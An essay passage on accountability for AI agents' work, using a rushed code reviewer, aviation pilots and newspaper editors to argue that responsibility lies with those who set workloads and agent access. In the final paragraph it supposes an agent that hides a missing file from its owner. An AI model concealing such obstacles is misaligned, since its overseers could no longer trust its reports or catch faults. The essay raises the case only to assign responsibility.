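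### Can someone be responsible for work they can't check?

In a hypothetical team, a reviewer who has 15 minutes for each change approves one that charges customers twice. She might have found the fault if she'd had half an hour. Blaming her would be unfair if she did her best in the time she had, and it wouldn't prevent the next fault, because whoever replaced her would have the same 15 minutes.

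There is still a good case for holding a named person responsible for an agent's work, since otherwise nobody has much reason to check it. Armstrong and Shah describe this as a moral hazard, because workers can use AI to produce something that looks impressive, pass it on, and expect that nobody will trace the errors back to them. Managers face the same temptation on a larger scale, because the extra output appears at once, while the faults may appear much later and in someone else's department.

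Aviation shows that people can be responsible for a machine that does most of the work. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, yet US rules make the pilots legally responsible for the aircraft. The article uses this as an example of people taking the blame for systems they only partly control. But pilots also have training and authority, including the right to refuse to take off. If agents had owners with similar authority, someone would have both a reason and the right to say that an agent isn't ready.

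This argument doesn't require the owner to check everything. A newspaper editor answers for articles she hasn't read, because she decides whom to hire, what needs a second look and when to publish a correction. Similarly, a person who can't check 200 changes a week can still decide what an agent can access, how much it produces and how many hours people get for review. It is fair to hold them responsible for those decisions, and for finding and repairing the damage when something goes wrong.

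For the double charge, whoever doubled the output without adding review hours is therefore mainly responsible. The reviewer is responsible for using her 15 minutes properly and for saying that they aren't enough. She deserves some of the blame if she approved the change without opening it or hid that she hadn't read it.

An agent's named owner is just another moral crumple zone if they can't reduce its workload or switch it off without permission from the executive who set the output target. In that case, the executive should be the owner. The developer also controls things that no customer can, such as whether the agent reports obstacles. If an agent hides the fact that a file was missing and its owner had no reasonable way to find out, much of the responsibility should fall on the developer.
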